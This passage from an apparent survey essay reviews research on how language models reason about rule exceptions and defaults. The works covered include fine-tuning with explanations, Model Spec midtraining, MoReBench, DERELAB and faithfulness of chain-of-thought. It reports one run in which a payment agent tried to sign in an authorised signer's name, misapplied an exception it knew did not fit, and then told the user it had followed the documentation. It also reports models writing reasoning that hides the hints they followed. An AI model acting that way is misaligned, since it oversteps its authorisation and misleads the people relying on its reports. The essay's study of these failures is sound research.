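The paper's abstract concludes that explanations were critical. This fits the results for GPT-4o but not for Gemini, which came closer to people's decisions when trained on answers alone. The comparison is also cleaner for Gemini, because both versions were trained on data from all 303 participants on all ten scenarios. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets for GPT-4o, so the version trained on answers had 303 examples for each of four scenarios, while the version trained on explanations had 50 for each of five. The version trained on explanations did better with fewer examples, which is impressive, but the two averages don't cover the same scenarios. *From Literal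 to Liberal* (2025) takes the study to show that a model has to be taught how to reason about exceptions, and proposes a structured prompt as a cheaper way to do it. The Gemini results don't support such a general conclusion.

The new scenarios are the study's closest equivalent to an unforeseen exception. On these, both explanation-trained models were much closer to people than before training. Their refusals also followed the severity of each case, so they had not simply learned to say yes more often. But DiSorbo and colleagues give no comparable figures for models trained on bare answers, so the study doesn't show that explanations made the learning carry over to new scenarios.

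The examples each began with "Yes" or "No" and gave the explanation afterwards, so a model trained on them writes its verdict first. The explanations may have changed the model during training, but the explanation it writes in a given answer comes after the verdict and so cannot influence it.

Matching people's judgements is not always the right aim either. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness may be better where an exception has serious legal consequences, and add that professionals might bend rules less than the laypeople they recruited. A model can also apply exceptions too readily. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which a small model, Gemma 4 12B, had to pay out a research grant, but the payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. The written procedure allowed an exception for re-sending a payment that the bank had returned, which had not happened here.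 The model first tried to sign in the name of an authorised signer, but the software rejected this. When prompted again to finish, it noted what the exception was for and then used it anyway. When the user stated the same rule directly, the model kept to it through six further prompts. This is one run of one model, but it shows that a model can identify the purpose of an exception and still misapply it.

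### Explaining the principles first

A developer can also teach a model the reasons for a behaviour before showing it examples. Anthropic describes one such method, Model Spec Midtraining, on its Alignment Science Blog. A Model Spec is a document that sets out how a model should behave. The developer first trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss what the spec requires and why, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of the behaviour.

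One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the reasons. One model learned from a spec that explained a set of cheese preferences by affordability, and another from a spec that explained them by pro-American values. Both then received identical fine-tuning on those preferences. On new questions, each model generalised to the value in its own spec. Explanations therefore matter even to someone who cares only about verdicts. But the method would presumably teach a bad explanation as effectively as a good one, and a preference for cheese is much simpler than a conflict between duties.

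The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports research from the Anthropic Fellows Program, which found that models followed their intended values better when they first learned the reasons for them, even in situations not covered in training. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reaches a similar conclusion about the company's own models. Demonstrations alone were often insufficient, teaching the principles behind them could work better, and combining the two appeared to work best. Useful training material included fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably and conversations in which Claude advises someone with an ethical problem. Anthropic is evaluating its own methods, so independent tests would be valuable.

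Developers now give their models both rules and reasons. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to recall its written safety policies and work out how they apply before answering, a method it calls deliberative alignment. Its Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them and treats some behaviours as defaults that a developer or user may change. This resembles a priority order based on authority, though a trained model applies it instead of a solver. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic explains the reasons for most of its guidance and generally favours judgement over strict rules. It thus treats most of its norms as defeasible, but it also keeps a short list of hard constraints that are meant to hold however persuasive the argument for an exception seems.

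Two reinforcement learning experiments that trained models on moral reasoning had mixed results. *MoralReason* (2025) added reasoning in the style of particular ethical theories to 680 ambiguous scenarios. After training, models followed the assigned theory more closely in unseen scenarios, with gains of 0.757 on the paper's alignment score for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology. The score doesn't measure whether the theory gives the right verdict. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model argued dilemmas taken from literature and learned from its own judgements of which argument was better. Afterwards, changes in how a dilemma was presented reversed its decision half as often, but its accuracy on separate moral tests fell and it became more likely to accept a question's framing.

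### Grading the reasoning

A test of verdicts will miss the difference between two models that reach the same verdict for different reasons. Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues designed *MoReBench* (2025) to grade the reasoning instead. It contains 1,000 moral scenarios in which an AI system either advises a person or has to act on its own. The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates, to write criteria for good reasoning about each scenario. A second expert reviewed each list. The benchmark has 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per scenario, each weighted from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important).

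A much shortened list for the lecturer at the pond might look like this:

- +3: recognises that the child could die
- +2: explains why the danger outweighs the promise
- +1: mentions that she owes her students an apology
- −3: recommends walking on to the lecture

Chiu and colleagues applied their criteria mainly to "thinking traces", the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, decided whether each trace met each criterion. The table shows the average share of criteria that 14 models satisfied.

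| What the criteria cover | Average (%) |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7 |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6 |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on one another | 47.9 |
| Helping the person decide what to do | 50.1 |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1 |

The paper's text gives 41.5 per cent for the third row, but the individual models' scores average 47.9. This row is the closest to what Horty's theory describes because it covers trade-offs between conflicting considerations. Its scores ranged from 26.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1 for Qwen3-235B. The models are from 2025, so the strongest current systems may score differently.

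To check that the criteria did not favour a particular verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. This makes the benchmark unusual, because a model can reach either verdict in a dilemma and still score well.

MoReBench scores correlated only weakly (between −0.245 and 0.216) with scores on four well-known tests of user preference, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Chiu and colleagues infer that skill in those areas does not predict skill in moral reasoning, but with so few models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

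Other results raise doubts about what the scores measure. The largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, while smaller ones write longer traces that meet more criteria. When they corrected for trace length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. They also could see only a generated summary of the trace for models such as GPT-5.

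*Position* (2026) argues that the length correction creates the opposite problem by rewarding short answers that meet the criteria without showing the reasoning. It also points out that mentioning a consideration is different from using it. In the pond example, an answer could mention the danger and the apology, recommend the rescue, and lose only two of the nine points at stake for never explaining why the danger outweighs the promise. The table of stored answers described earlier could earn the other seven if its designer added a few sentences to the entry.

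### Withdrawing a conclusion

Researchers can test defeasible inference more directly by removing the moral content. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on problems based on 20 patterns from the literature on nonmonotonic logic, including the Nixon Diamond and Lifschitz's heavy blocks. Several of the strongest models did well, but most either failed to distinguish defeasible inference from deduction or read generics such as "birds fly" as universal statements. Chain-of-thought prompting often lowered accuracy, by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75 per cent without it.

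*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models take back a conclusion when a new fact defeats it. Each conversation starts with default rules about made-up things such as "Kitylu", so a model can't rely on what it already knows about real things such as penguins. The researchers then add facts one at a time and ask after each whether a given conclusion follows. In the problems about defaults, they also ask whether the fact strengthened or weakened the case for the conclusion.

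The important turns are those where a model has accepted the conclusion and the next fact defeats it. On these turns in the default problems, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini correctly said that the new fact weakened the conclusion in 95.4 per cent of cases, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still held in only 20.3 per cent. This is like agreeing that the drowning child counts against going to the lecture, but still concluding that the lecturer should go.

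Longer reasoning can help a great deal. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on facts that supported its earlier answer than on facts that defeated it. With thinking on, the difference was about one point. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but its difference was 67 points. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that prompting a model to reason step by step could lower accuracy, so the benefit seems to depend on how developers train a model to reason, not just on whether it writes out steps.

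*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests models on harder problems in a formal system of arguments that, like Horty's, distinguishes rebutting a conclusion from undercutting the inference behind it. A program computes the correct answers. Of 18 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4 per cent of the problems completely, but only 57.5 per cent of those that asked where the support for a rejected conclusion fails and what defeats it. A machine needs that ability to explain why a promise was overridden. The comparison left out Claude and OpenAI's proprietary models, so it doesn't show how well the best systems do.

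Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with rewards based mainly on whether its answers were correct. Its success rate on new problems of the same kinds rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the model had to change a theory to produce a required result, and it improved much less at working out what a given theory implies. The skill also carried over poorly to ordinary language. On a separate test of belief revision, the model almost never withdrew an earlier conclusion when it should have, before or after the training.

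These tests supply the rules. In *ABD* (2026), however, the rules do not fit the observations, and a model has to propose another rule to identify the exceptions. The stronger of the eleven frontier models tested soon found valid rules so reliably that the benchmark also scores how few exceptions each rule needs. Horty's logic leaves proposing exceptions to the designer, so a language model might suggest some for people to check before adding them to a default theory.

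### Whether the written reasons produced the answer

Grading a model's written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer only if the reasoning helped produce that answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does in 2025 by adding hints to questions. Reasoning models often changed their answer to match the hint and wrote reasoning that supported the new answer without mentioning the hint.

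The experiments on exceptions and defaults point to the same problem. GPT-4o refused to spend the extra cent whichever theory it had to apply, and only its argument changed, which suggests that it fitted the argument to the refusal. Sadhu and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B correctly recognised 97 per cent of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion when they asked for the verdict first, but only 26 per cent when they asked about the effect of the new fact first. Its answer about the effect was therefore not a stable report of a judgement that had shaped the verdict.

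The payment agent's final message was misleading in a different way. The agent told the user it had paid "as per the documentation", although its earlier reasoning had recorded that the exception was for returned payments. Its reasoning was more informative than its explanation to the user. Chiu and colleagues compared models' scores for their reasoning traces with their scores for final answers. The correlation was 0.47 with the correction for length and 0.21 without it, and neither was statistically significant.

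*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that models engage in "moral ventriloquism": training gives them the phrasing of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. The paper argues that if models learned to reason morally as they got larger, their explanations should become more advanced and vary with context as people's do, instead of clustering at the most advanced stages regardless of the model. The comparison with people is only suggestive, since a machine could learn good moral reasoning without passing through a child's stages. Stronger evidence would be a mismatch between the reasons a model states and the actions it chooses, which the paper also examines.

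Developers also report limits to what they can learn by monitoring models' written reasoning. This reasoning can still be useful, as the payment agent's was, and Chiu and colleagues expect it to be most informative when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing down its steps.

Checking whether a reason affected the verdict requires an experiment. In Horty's theory this is easy, because we can delete the default about rescue, recompute the extension and see that the lecturer now ought to teach. In a language model, deleting a sentence about the child from the trace may leave the verdict unchanged, either because the danger never mattered or because the model still represents it internally. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that MoReBench and similar tests judge the process from outside. The paper instead examines the model's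 hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next word, and changes them directly.
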